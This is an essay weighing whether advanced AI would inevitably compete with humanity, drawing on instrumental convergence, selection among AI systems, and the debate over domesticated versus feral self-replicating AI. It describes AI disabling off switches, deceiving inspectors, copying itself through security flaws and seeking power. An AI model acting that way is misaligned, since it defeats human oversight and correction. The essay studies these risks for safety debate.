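# Whether AI systems would inevitably compete with humanity, and how far that depends on their design

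## What it would mean for AI to compete with humanity

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work which otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, planning, programming or proving theorems. As these systems have become more capable, people have come to disagree about whether they will compete with humanity. Some people hold the *design claim*, that this depends on how people build them. In its strongest form, the claim is that an AI will compete with humanity only if somebody builds it to. Others hold the *inevitability claim*, that sufficiently advanced AI would compete with humanity whatever its designers intended.

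On 1 May 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the company wants "to build tools to augment and elevate people," not "entities to replace them" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*). He posted this amid a run of layoffs that many executives blamed on AI. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*, he added that "jobs doomerism" was probably wrong in the long term.

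In September Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, described how an AI could compete with humans without malice or instructions to do so. He imagined a system given the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would work out that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. Even so, a system much smarter than humans would often take control away from them "because that's the way to get stuff done", as Ma reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026).

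Both statements can be true, because Altman described what a company wants to make, while Hinton described what a system might do whatever its makers intend. Hinton did not call the outcome unavoidable, since an AI whose main concern was human well-being might be safer. Altman does not treat safety as automatic. He wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that a good outcome was "not guaranteed", and in September he warned against losing control of powerful systems, as Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Torres, a philosopher, objects that the May remark is inconsistent with Altman's earlier statements, including that "entire classes of jobs will go away" and that humanity's best chance of surviving superintelligent machines is to merge with them. This is a fair criticism of Altman's consistency, but it does not settle whether anyone could build what the remark describes.

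### Competition, conflict, accident and misuse

Parties are in *competition* when one getting more of what it pursues leaves another with less. Two bakeries on one street compete for customers even if neither baker dislikes or thinks about the other. *Conflict* is competition through force, sabotage or deception rather than exchange or agreed rules, as when one baker cuts the other's power cable. An *accident* is a harm that serves nobody's purpose, such as a fire caused by a faulty oven thermostat. In *misuse*, the tool works as it should and the person using it is at fault, as when a burglar forces the till with the baker's bread knife.

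People who worry about AI often have only one of these in mind. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, expects much more harm from people who send AI on destructive missions than from AI that turns on people. That view is about misuse, and someone could share it and still think competition is a serious problem.

Competition is also different from conflict, and can occur without it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. The country might be hostile, or it might hire itself out to terrorists or a dictator. But even if it only traded peacefully, Amodei thinks it could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth to an extreme degree.

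An AI could do great harm without any hostility, which makes competition harder to distinguish from accident. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider this the most important worry about AI far beyond human ability. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant. The engineer has nothing against ants, but the flooding is not an accident in the sense above, because the plant gets the valley and the ants lose it. It would be an accident if the dam burst and drowned a different anthill downstream.

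The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks. Competition between AI and humanity falls under two of these headings. The report lists loss of control, a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. It lists effects on the labour market under systemic risks.

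### Agents, tools and goals

An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out actions over time to bring about some result. A *tool AI* answers or advises but does not act in the world on its own initiative. A program that shows a driver the quickest route is a tool, and a car that drives itself there is an agent. An agent's *final goal* is what it pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is one it pursues because it helps with something else, as when someone saves money to buy a house. Hinton's word "subgoal" means much the same. In the carbon dioxide story, taking control is a subgoal of cleaning the air.

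An AI could compete with humanity without having feelings. A chess program pursues checkmate in the sense that its moves lead there against many different defences. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI would not have to be conscious to be a threat, because training can produce strategic behaviour with or without conscious experience.

In everyday speech, "tool" has a looser meaning. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) divides tools into those that people work with and those that do a job without oversight, such as dishwashers, cash machines and automatic gearboxes. The automatic ones replace human skill, and most new drivers will never learn to use a clutch. Tools can therefore put people out of work, and some people can use them to compete with others, but only an agent can itself be a competitor because a tool pursues no goals. When a restaurant buys a dishwasher and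 lets the kitchen porter go, the owner gains what the porter loses, so the competition is between those two people.

This affects how to read Altman's remark. Five weeks after he made it, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) listed among OpenAI's main goals an automated AI researcher, a system that would increasingly do the research itself while remaining "steerable, accountable, and connected to people". Such a system is an agent, and is a tool only in the sense that it is meant to serve somebody. Whether a system can both serve people and act independently is a large part of the dispute, and calling the system a tool cannot settle it.

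The way developers make today's systems limits what "design" can mean. A developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and runs an enormous amount of text through it. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. After this stage, called *pre-training*, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. In *post-training*, the developer has the network attempt tasks and scores the attempts, and a similar procedure adjusts the numbers to favour whatever produced high scores, or "rewards". Improvements in ability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

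No one writes a final goal into the machine during this process. Amodei says the work is closer to "growing" something than to "building" it. The reward is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and Rendall and colleagues point out that it shapes what a system does but leaves the reason largely unknown. Many different goals could lead to the same good behaviour in training, much as a student who loves chemistry and one who wants to please a parent may hand in the same exam paper. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its designers or users intended.

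### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call competition with AI inevitable can mean quite different things by it.

One possible meaning is that any sufficiently intelligent machine would want to be dominant. Franzen also infers what an AI would want from its intelligence, but reaches an optimistic conclusion, believing that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. Rendall and colleagues note that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral insights, and add that an AI might recognise such insights without acting on them.

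Competition could also be inevitable in the sense that almost any goal would lead an AI to it. On this view, intelligence brings no particular desires, but a capable agent with nearly any desire has a reason to seek *power*, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, claims more cautiously that agents much more intelligent than humans would plausibly have an incentive to seek power if their objectives were "problematic". The underlying idea is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share instrumental goals such as survival and resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has defended a version of the thesis strong enough to support the conclusion.

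The remaining meaning is that market and political pressure will lead somebody to build competing systems whatever anyone else decides, which has little to do with how the machines work internally. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, call the choice between tools that assist workers and agents that replace them "a false choice". They argue that a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, so the robots will be cheaper and someone will make them. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, and their essay ends with a job advertisement, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Drago (2025) replies in *Technocalvinism* that the outcome is not predetermined and that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. Even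 if Barnett and colleagues are right, it follows only that machines will take over people's jobs, not that the machines will fight anyone.

Rendall and colleagues expect governments to want AI that serves their national interests, and they expect governments that do not put power first to lose influence to those that do. An AI could then be perfectly obedient and still be part of a dangerous contest between states.

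The best-known pessimists claim something narrower than inevitability. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) argues that smarter-than-human AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth, but only if its builders use "anything remotely like the current techniques". In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set the same condition, describe wrong goals as "very likely" rather than certain, and believe that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. These claims are about current methods and leave open the possibility that another method would work.

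### What the design claim does and doesn't need

The claim that competition depends on design has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that only AI systems that people build to compete with humanity will do so. The weak version is that people could build some advanced AI systems that would not compete.

A single advanced AI that competed although nobody built it to would refute the strong version of the design claim, but not the weak one. Someone who thinks that every possible advanced AI would compete must reject the weak version too. A person can therefore reject both the strong version and strict inevitability, as many do. Amodei, for example, treats the risk as real but its size as uncertain, and rejects two extreme views. The first is that an AI trained to follow instructions could no more go rogue than a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner. Against this, he cites the deception,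 blackmail and cheating that developers have already seen in their models. The second is that training will inevitably make AI seek power. He says that people who hold this view mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof.

Two distinctions keep the dispute going. The first is between competing and aiming to compete. The bakers, Hawking's engineer and the carbon dioxide machine all leave someone else with less, though none of them needs to have that as a goal. The argument that "nobody will build an AI to compete with us, so it won't" overlooks this distinction.

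The other gap is between someone being able to design AI safely and everyone doing so. Altman and Pachocki mention the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seatbelts, traffic laws and crash testing. They also concede that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that twenty developers build advanced AI and each has a 95 percent chance of using a safe design. If their chances are independent, the probability that all twenty do so is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. If all twenty copy the same method, the probability is 95 percent, but in the remaining 5 percent of cases every system is unsafe.

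If one system were unsafe and nineteen were safe, the harm would depend partly on whether the safe ones could help stop it. Franzen counts other powerful AIs on humanity's side among humanity's defences, but they would help only if they were about as strong as the unsafe system and people noticed the trouble in time.

The dispute then divides into eight questions. Their order matters because the answer to an early one can make a later one unnecessary. For example, if intelligence alone made a machine domineering, there would be little point in asking how to design an intelligent machine that isn't.

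1. Does intelligence, or natural selection, give machines a drive to dominate?
2. If it doesn't, does almost any goal still make power useful?
3. Would an AI to which power is useful actually go after it?
4. Could people avoid the problem by keeping AI a tool?
5. If they want agents, can they build one that lets them switch it off?
6. Does training produce the design that the developers intended?
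7. Can firms, governments and labour markets bring about competition that nobody designed?
8. Must beings with different goals come into conflict at all, or can they trade and settle?

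## Whether intelligence or natural selection gives machines a drive to dominate

People who expect intelligent machines to be domineering often reason from the example of humans, the most intelligent species on Earth, who have pushed aside or taken control of most other species. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich write in *The Selfish Machine?* that people and their livestock now make up more than 96 percent of the total mass of mammals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the worry that machines could do the same to people the "gorilla problem", because gorillas now depend on humans, their more intelligent relatives, for survival.

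The comparison with humans does not show which human trait caused the harm. Humans are intelligent, but they are also products of natural selection, which favored ancestors that ate, fought and bred more successfully than their rivals. If the drive to dominate comes from that history, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and have no wish to rule anyone.

### Ambition as a product of evolution

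The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for years that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. In a passage that Boudry quotes in an essay for Human Progress, Pinker writes that no "law of complex systems" turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors". He gives women as a counterexample, calling them a highly advanced form of intelligence that evolved without this defect. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made a similar case in 2019. In Boudry and Friederich's summary, they argued that digital systems have no reason to develop a human-like drive for dominance because natural selection did not make them.

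Natural selection preserves traits that help a creature leave descendants. A wolf that wins its fights eats first and has more pups, and the pups inherit some of its temper. After enough generations, animals want food, safety and rank for their own sake. Intelligence helps them get these things, but the desire for them came from selection. By this reasoning, a machine that acquired its intelligence in some other way would have the ability to pursue such things but no desire to.

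Boudry also distinguishes a machine's goals from an organism's. A chess program "wants" to checkmate its opponent, but only within one game, or even one move. No chess program resists when somebody unplugs it just before it delivers mate. An organism has standing goals. Hunger, fear and concern for status persist from one situation to the next, and the organism fights off anybody who tries to change its goals. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry blames much of the fear of AI on the accident that English has one word, "goal", for both kinds. He agrees with the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan that a superintelligent machine would simply "sit there waiting for some input from us".

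Pinker's counterexample, women, shows only that evolution and high intelligence together don't always produce conquerors. Women are as much a product of evolution as men are, and they aren't an example of minds without interests of their own. Boudry concedes in a footnote that they have a strong instinct for self-preservation and won't let others meddle with their life goals.

The chess comparison has a different problem. A chess program's goal is narrow because its programmers had no use for a broader one, whereas customers will pay for an agent that keeps working on a job for hours or days. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with *situational awareness*, meaning some grasp of what they are, how their developers trained them and how they affect the world. They accept that such a system would be an agent in something close to the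 full human sense, and they would call it selfish if its own continued existence were an unconditional goal, whatever its designers wanted. The chess program shows that people can build a capable system with bounded goals, which supports the weak design claim, but it doesn't show what goals every capable system will have.

Machines might also acquire evolved motives indirectly, because language models learn from text written by people, and people lie, scheme and beg for their lives. Boudry grants that a model can reproduce all of this, although he interprets the alarming experiments as role-play. Even role-play could cause harm if the model has access to a bank account.

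The most serious difficulty is that the best-known scenarios don't involve a lust for power. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with the grim ending of "AI 2027", a forecast the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In that story, an AI spends about three months building factories and solar panels around people, then kills them because it finds them "too much of an impediment". The scenario resembles Hawking's example of the engineer and the anthill. Readers commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker's phrase "alpha-male lust for domination" misses the other side's point, which is about instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is a separate argument, and the evolutionary origin of human ambition does not answer it.

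Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) takes the sceptical case further, suggesting that stories about machines with a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. That may be true of the stories, but people can have bad reasons for fearing something that is in fact dangerous. The argument from evolved motives shows only that we can't infer from machines' intelligence alone that they will be domineering.

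### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general principle behind this the *orthogonality thesis*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" here means that the two can vary independently. There are some exceptions. For example, a thermostat can't pursue world peace, because it has no way to represent it, and a highly intelligent agent whose final goal was to be stupid would soon make itself less intelligent.

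"Intelligence" here means skill at working out how to bring about a given result. Suppose a strong chess player wants to beat a rival on Saturday and to lose to a grandchild on Sunday without the child noticing. Both games require the same skill at seeing where each move leads, and losing convincingly may be harder. The player can't learn from the position on the board which result to want. Boudry goes further and says we can imagine an intelligence with no overarching ends, which understands things without striving for anything.

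The thesis is a claim about which combinations are possible, and it doesn't imply that they are all equally likely. A pack of cards can be in any order, but some orders are much more likely than others if somebody has just sorted it. Similarly, the goals an AI ends up with depend on how people make it.

Both camps can rightly use the thesis that intelligence doesn't fix goals. Pinker and Boudry need it to argue that a very intelligent machine could lack ambition, and people who fear AI need it to argue that such a machine could be unkind. Anybody who accepts the first conclusion because of this thesis has to accept the second as well.

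The thesis rules out inferring a system's goals from its intelligence, which undermines Franzen's hope that a powerful enough AI would value humanity. There are a few ways to repair the argument.

Franzen could say that human life really is valuable and that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover this, but as Rendall and colleagues pointed out, it might not act on the discovery. A good con artist understands what the victims want and how much the loss will hurt them, and uses that understanding to rob them. Even if an AI found people useful, as Franzen could also argue, they would be safe only until it found something more useful.

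A better version of the argument is that AI systems learn from human writing, and that the companies training them try hard to make them care about people. This is plausible, and it may turn out to be the main reason for optimism. But the benevolence would then come from training rather than intelligence, and a more intelligent system trained differently could lack it. The argument therefore becomes a version of the claim that AI behavior depends on design, and its success depends on how well training works.

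Franzen's conclusion is also less reassuring than it seems. He says that such an AI wouldn't exterminate people "deliberately", but it could still wipe them out as a side effect of pursuing another goal. It could also value humanity's existence and still take control of it, just as many people are fond of gorillas even though humans dominate them. The blogger Noah Smith, whom Boudry quotes, hopes that AIs which have subjugated people will let them live as "well-cared-for pets". Such AIs would value humanity but would still have won the competition for power.

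### Selection among AI systems

The argument from evolved motives assumes that natural selection shaped humans and will not shape machines. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, rejects the second assumption. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he starts from the premises that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if nobody designs them to be.

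Natural selection can occur without DNA or even life. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, and Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all of them.

1. *Variation*: the individuals in a population differ. Companies, armies and private users want different things from their AI agents, so there will be many agents with different goals and abilities.
2. *Retention*: later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers customise old versions and reuse the same data, network designs and training tasks, even when they train a new system from scratch.
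3. *Differential fitness*: some variants spread faster than others. People copy or imitate the systems that do well and drop the rest.

Hendrycks uses web browsers to show how one design can displace another through evolution without biological reproduction. Google's Chrome spread as it added features that users liked, while Internet Explorer became known as slow and insecure and lost its users. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022, and its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

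Small advantages are enough. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1 percent of all running AI agents belong to a variant that copies itself 10 percent faster than the others. At the start there is one copy of the variant for every 99 other agents. Each round of copying multiplies that ratio by 1.1, so after *n* rounds the variant's share of the population is

1.1^*n* / (1.1^*n* + 99).

The variant's share reaches one half when 1.1^*n* equals 99, which happens at *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 rounds. The variant has only 9 percent of the population after 24 rounds, but 99 percent after 97. Reaching half takes 48 years if a round is an annual product release, but seven weeks if the agents copy themselves once a day. Hendrycks stresses this point because evolutionary change depends on the number of generations, and AI generations could be very short.

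The calculation comes out the same whatever makes the variant copy faster, even if it is greater accuracy or politeness. Hendrycks therefore needs a reason to think that selfish agents in particular will have the advantage, and his main one is that they have more options. For example, an agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that an agent instructed "don't break the law" can do, plus some profitable things that are illegal. Agents that only appear useful may also spread as successfully as agents that are useful.

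Animals sometimes help each other, usually because they are related or expect a favour in return. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people, because AIs aren't related to humans and sufficiently advanced ones would eventually need nothing from them. He also expects the process to reinforce itself, since people will have less influence over the next generation of AIs once AIs are developing it.

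In this argument, Hendrycks uses "selfish" as a technical term for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. A cuckoo is selfish in this sense when it lays its eggs in another bird's nest, and an AI often is when it automates a task and leaves somebody jobless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) extends the term to AIs that help people develop more intelligent systems which happen to be harder for humans to understand. Such a broad definition makes the argument's conclusion easier to reach but less meaningful. A spreadsheet program that put a bookkeeper out of work would seem to qualify as selfish, although it competes with people only in a loose sense and has nothing like a drive to dominate.

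In lecture slides with the same title as the paper, Hendrycks (2024) wrote that some misalignment is "inevitable given natural selection". Hendrycks is more cautious in the paper, which proposes remedies such as designing AI agents' motives carefully and building institutions that encourage cooperation. Hendrycks also acknowledges there that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition on which selection depends. So even this argument supports the inevitability claim only if people allow selection to continue.

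### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but they object that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But when a dog bites people, its owners usually kill it or stop it from breeding, and over many generations this has made most dogs meek. So selection does not by itself lead to selfishness, although blind selection often does. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting from the broad meaning of "natural selection", which includes breeding, to the narrow one, which covers only blind selection.

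Biologists usually decide whether an animal is domesticated by asking who controls its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich apply the same test to AI. People at OpenAI decided what to build, keep and release; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has argued that under such an arrangement, the systems with "even a slight edge in serving us better" will multiply.

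A breeder can change the outcome of the earlier example. If people inspect the agents after every round and delete a fraction *d* of the fast-copying variant, the variant grows by a factor of 1.1 × (1 − *d*) per round relative to the rest. This factor is below 1, so the variant declines, when *d* is above one eleventh, or about 9 percent. Inspectors who catch one copy in ten will slowly drive the variant out. If they catch only one in twenty, the factor is 1.045, and the variant still reaches half of the population, but takes about 104 rounds.

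The outcome then depends on how good the inspectors are, and this has become the centre of the dispute. In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI*, a warning about AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They don't find the breeder scenarios very reassuring.

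One of their reasons is that farmers bred animals and plants for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which have no bearing on whether people can control them, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive capacity. Humans have kept control of other species largely because they had more of that capacity. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that programmers have been breeding chess computers for cognitive capacity for decades, and that the machines are no harder to control now than at the start. That is true, but a chess computer only gets better at chess. A general-purpose agent gets better at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, all of which would help it to evade control if it had any reason to. Boudry is right that ability doesn't supply the reason, but greater ability makes it more dangerous to be wrong about whether the agent has one.

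Breeders also have to judge by outward behaviour. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes rare but catastrophic failures difficult to find in advance. Boudry replies that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia without knowing any genetics. Unlike a dog, however, an AI with situational awareness might work out what the breeder is looking for, and could then behave well only while being inspected.

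Boudry and Friederich point out that an AI would already have to be somewhat selfish to want to hide its selfishness, so such deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair criticism of Hendrycks, but it matters less for the wider question, because a bad goal might arise by accident in training, and a breeder who couldn't see it would keep breeding from the AI that had it.

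Boudry and Friederich caution that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. The traits of domesticated machines depend on what their breeders want. Rivalry among firms may affect that, but not necessarily for the worse. Boudry and Friederich note that airlines compete fiercely and that flying has become much safer, because passengers and regulators punish airlines for crashes.

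The philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if the breeders lost or gave up control, the machines might well seek dominance and fight anyone who tried to switch them off. As an example, they quote a thought experiment by Domingos called "Robotic Park", in which the military tries to breed the ultimate soldier. A wall surrounds a robot factory and ten thousand square miles of jungle, where millions of robots fight for control of the factory. The winners program its 3-D printers to make more of their own kind, and the robots become smarter and deadlier with each generation.

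Robotic Park is consistent with the strong design claim, because somebody built it to produce fighters. An AI that "goes feral", as escaped domestic animals do, is a harder case. Such a system would copy itself without supervision, like a computer virus. If the copies varied, those best at finding computing power and avoiding deletion would leave the most descendants. After enough generations, people would be competing with machines that nobody had designed as competitors. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he thinks it plausible that a release is "bound to happen at some point", by accident or through malice. If he is right about that and about the effects of blind selection, the strong design claim will eventually prove false.

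Boudry doesn't expect this to be the end of the world. People have never stamped out computer viruses, but in several decades viruses haven't caused a true catastrophe, because defenders adapt too. Parasites seldom wipe out their hosts. He pictures a long arms race in which docile AIs hunt down the feral ones. But he also quotes a warning from Müller and colleagues that any attempt at control that isn't completely effective will select for the ability to evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

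Boudry also admits that human hunters, who drove many large animals to extinction in the last ice age, are an exception to his rule about parasites and predators. He answers that the hunters faced big, dumb prey, while feral AIs would face other AIs. That is a reasonable hope as long as the domesticated AIs are about as capable as the feral ones and stay on their owners' side.

### Breeding when AI helps to build its successors

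As of late 2026, AI does part of the work of building new AI, and companies such as OpenAI want it to do much more. This makes it harder to say who the breeder is. It helps to separate four jobs: proposing changes to a system, testing the results, choosing which versions to keep, and making copies.

AI is already taking over the work of modifying AI agents. A research system called the Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding agent from an archive and has a language model write a modified version. It then tests the new agent on programming problems, and the result largely determines whether that agent is used to produce further versions. Because modifying an agent is itself a coding task, the agents also become better at modifying themselves. Müller and colleagues regard this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because people picked the programming tests and none of the agents reproduces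 in the wild. He contrasts it with Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves inside a closed computer environment and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody set a standard of success for those programs, and parasites evolved among them, followed by parasites of the parasites. Boudry has the better case on this comparison, because the Darwin Gödel Machine is a form of selective breeding, even though a language model devises the variations.

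Control over copying is weaker because some developers publish their models' weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the network, and anybody who downloads them can copy and alter the model. Müller and colleagues think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of independent breeders, and that their different tastes make it less likely that everyone ends up with the same selfish type. He may well be right about the average model, but one person who selects for evading safety filters is enough to keep a line of such models going. A kennel club can at least strike a dangerous dog from its register, whereas nobody can recall a set of weights from every computer that holds a copy.

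Müller and colleagues also cite evidence that AI systems can copy themselves. In a 2025 study, systems did so without being explicitly prompted, and in a 2026 study, models copied themselves onto other machines by exploiting security flaws. Müller and colleagues say that evolution did not produce this behaviour. A feral population would also need variation that the copies inherit and enough time without interference. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, criticise the distinction between breeders and ecosystems for lacking measurable thresholds, so that a regulator couldn't tell when a system had crossed from one to the other. Without thresholds, Boudry can interpret these experiments as domestication, while Müller and colleagues interpret them as signs that domestication is ending.

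Domestication still describes AI development in 2026 better than natural selection does, since people choose which major systems to train and release. Hendrycks's picture fits best in marginal cases, where people share model weights freely or agents can copy themselves. Domestication is harder to apply if an AI takes over the testing and choosing as well. Boudry and Friederich argue that even this would not be natural selection, because a self-improving AI would plan its own development and have no reason to submit to a "bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution".

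They are probably right, but this makes their analogy with domestication less reassuring, because it relied on people doing the choosing, and people prefer docile machines. An AI that chose its own successors would choose according to whatever goal it was pursuing. Müller and colleagues want to prevent this by keeping the reproduction of AI systems under "absolute and complete" human control, according to their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. A company could technically comply with such a rule by having a person approve every new model. But if AI had written the code, designed the tests and summarised the results, that approval would give people control only to the extent that the person could spot a bad model and reject it.

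## The argument that almost any goal makes power useful

A machine with no inherited ambition could still compete with people if power helped it achieve its goal. Most people would rather have more money than less, so we can safely guess that a stranger would too, without knowing what they would spend it on. The instrumental convergence thesis applies the same reasoning to machines and power.

### A chess robot and a cup of coffee

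The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early statement of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would have certain drives, meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess, which he concluded would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would try to stay on, because it can't win games once somebody turns it off. It would also guard its goal, because it would win fewer games if somebody gave it a different one. Better software and more computing power would help it win more, so it would try to improve itself and get hold of other machines.

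Ordinary chess programs do none of this because, as Boudry noted, their goals don't reach beyond the game. Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, raised much the same objection in 2018. But Omohundro was describing a machine whose goal concerns games in the physical world and which can predict how its actions will affect those games.

Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some things would make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He finds the word "drive" misleading. Hardly anybody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but people with very different aims do it because failing to would get in the way of those aims.

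The full argument, from an AI's having a goal to its competing with people, has five premises:

1. The AI is an agent, and its final goal extends some way into the future.
2. For almost any such goal, the agent is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more resources.
3. The agent is intelligent enough to work this out.
4. It will therefore try to get these things, unless something else that it cares about outweighs them.
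5. People want some of the same things, or are able to interfere.

The premise about agency assumes that an advanced AI would pursue its goals fairly consistently. Omohundro defends this with an argument from economics. Suppose somebody prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $10 for each move to a preferred city. Starting in Memphis, they pay to move to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and have lost $30. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to find and remove such weaknesses until it maximises *expected utility*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also models agents as maximisers of expected utility but is sceptical of this kind of defence. This doubt matters little for the informal argument, because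 a person with inconsistent preferences can still see that money is useful.

The best-known illustration of the premise that almost any goal makes power useful comes from Stuart Russell. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 article for Scientific American, he imagined a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, and even to kill anybody who might interfere, although nobody had programmed it to want to survive. Russell's slides for a lecture at TU Wien give the reasoning in three steps: the robot must fetch the coffee, it can't do so if it is dead, and so it must disable the switch.

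Bostrom qualifies this thesis. An AI that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as another with the same goal keeps running. An AI might also change its goal on purpose. If nobody trusts it to keep its side of a bargain, for example, it could adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let others verify the change. The thesis therefore describes a tendency, and some agents in some situations will be exceptions.

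### Indifference and scarcity

In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to AI far more capable than any human. They say the problem is "not malice, but indifference". They expect an AI built with current methods to end up caring about many strange things, none of which would be best achieved by keeping people happy, alive and free. Nobody can predict what those things will be, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the steps towards them are easier to predict, just as drivers with different destinations all stop for fuel.

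They also argue that such an AI would not simply leave people alone, because humans who have built one superintelligence could build another. The second might demand a share of the available resources or destroy the first. The first AI would therefore have a reason to limit what people can do, even if they owned nothing it needed, and it would have to act before they finished the next machine. This is a reply to the hope that the universe is big enough for everybody.

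As with Hawking's engineer, competition can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a town and an AI that proves theorems share 100 megawatts from a power station. Each megawatt moved from the town to the AI lets the AI prove more theorems but leaves a thousand homes without heating.

The example depends on the electricity being scarce, but power in the general sense of being able to bring about outcomes isn't always scarce. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that if any of them named a different topping, the rest would go along. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But if the friends wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one could get their choice only if the others couldn't prevent it. Tarsney thinks power in such cases is at least partly a matter of rivalry.

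The informal argument is a serious problem for the strong design claim, since the chess robot, the coffee robot and the theorem prover would all compete with people even though nobody built them to. It gives much less support to the inevitability claim. Yudkowsky and Soares stress the word "almost" in "almost any goal", and accept that an AI much smarter than humans could care deeply about people. Bostrom offers the thesis as a way to predict what an AI will do when its goals are unknown. He says that if its designers manage to give it the goal they chose, one can predict its behaviour from that goal.

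### A theorem about keeping options open

The claim that power is useful for almost any goal can be studied mathematically. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) investigated whether the argument applies to intelligent agents in general or merely projects human instincts onto machines, as LeCun and Zador believed.

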